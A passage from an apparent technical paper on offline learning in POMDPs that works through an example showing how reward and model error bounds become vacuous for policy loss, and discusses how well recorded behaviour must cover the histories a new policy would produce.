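In the favourable example from the section on reward error, the transitions are exact, the observation distributions are off by at most 0.005, and $TB_r=r_\mu=1$. For 50 steps, the model part of the loss is at most 0.49. The refined reward bound of 1.35 limits the ordinary error in the weights to 1.51, so the reward part is at most 3.0. No policy can lose more than 2, so the reward guarantee is vacuous for the policy even though it was informative about the weights. The bound on the weights would have to fall by half before the bound on the policy's loss became useful.

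The argument also assumes that the learned model is accurate for every action the new policy might take. Pessimism can weaken this assumption. One can apply Zhan and colleagues' theorem, which does not cover hidden states, to a POMDP by treating the whole history as the visible state. The belief-based reward is then a reward on trajectories, which their method allows.

The recorded behaviour must cover the histories that the new policy would produce. The ratio of the probabilities that two policies produce the same history depends only on their action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel. If the recorded behaviour picked one of two actions at random for 10 steps, a deterministic policy has a ratio of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If all the recordings followed one fixed action sequence, as Zolnouri and Cayci's EM theorem requires, the ratio is infinite for any policy that does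 something else. These ratios are worst cases. A POMDP with few parameters can need much less coverage, because what the learner finds out about the alarm after one history also applies after the others.
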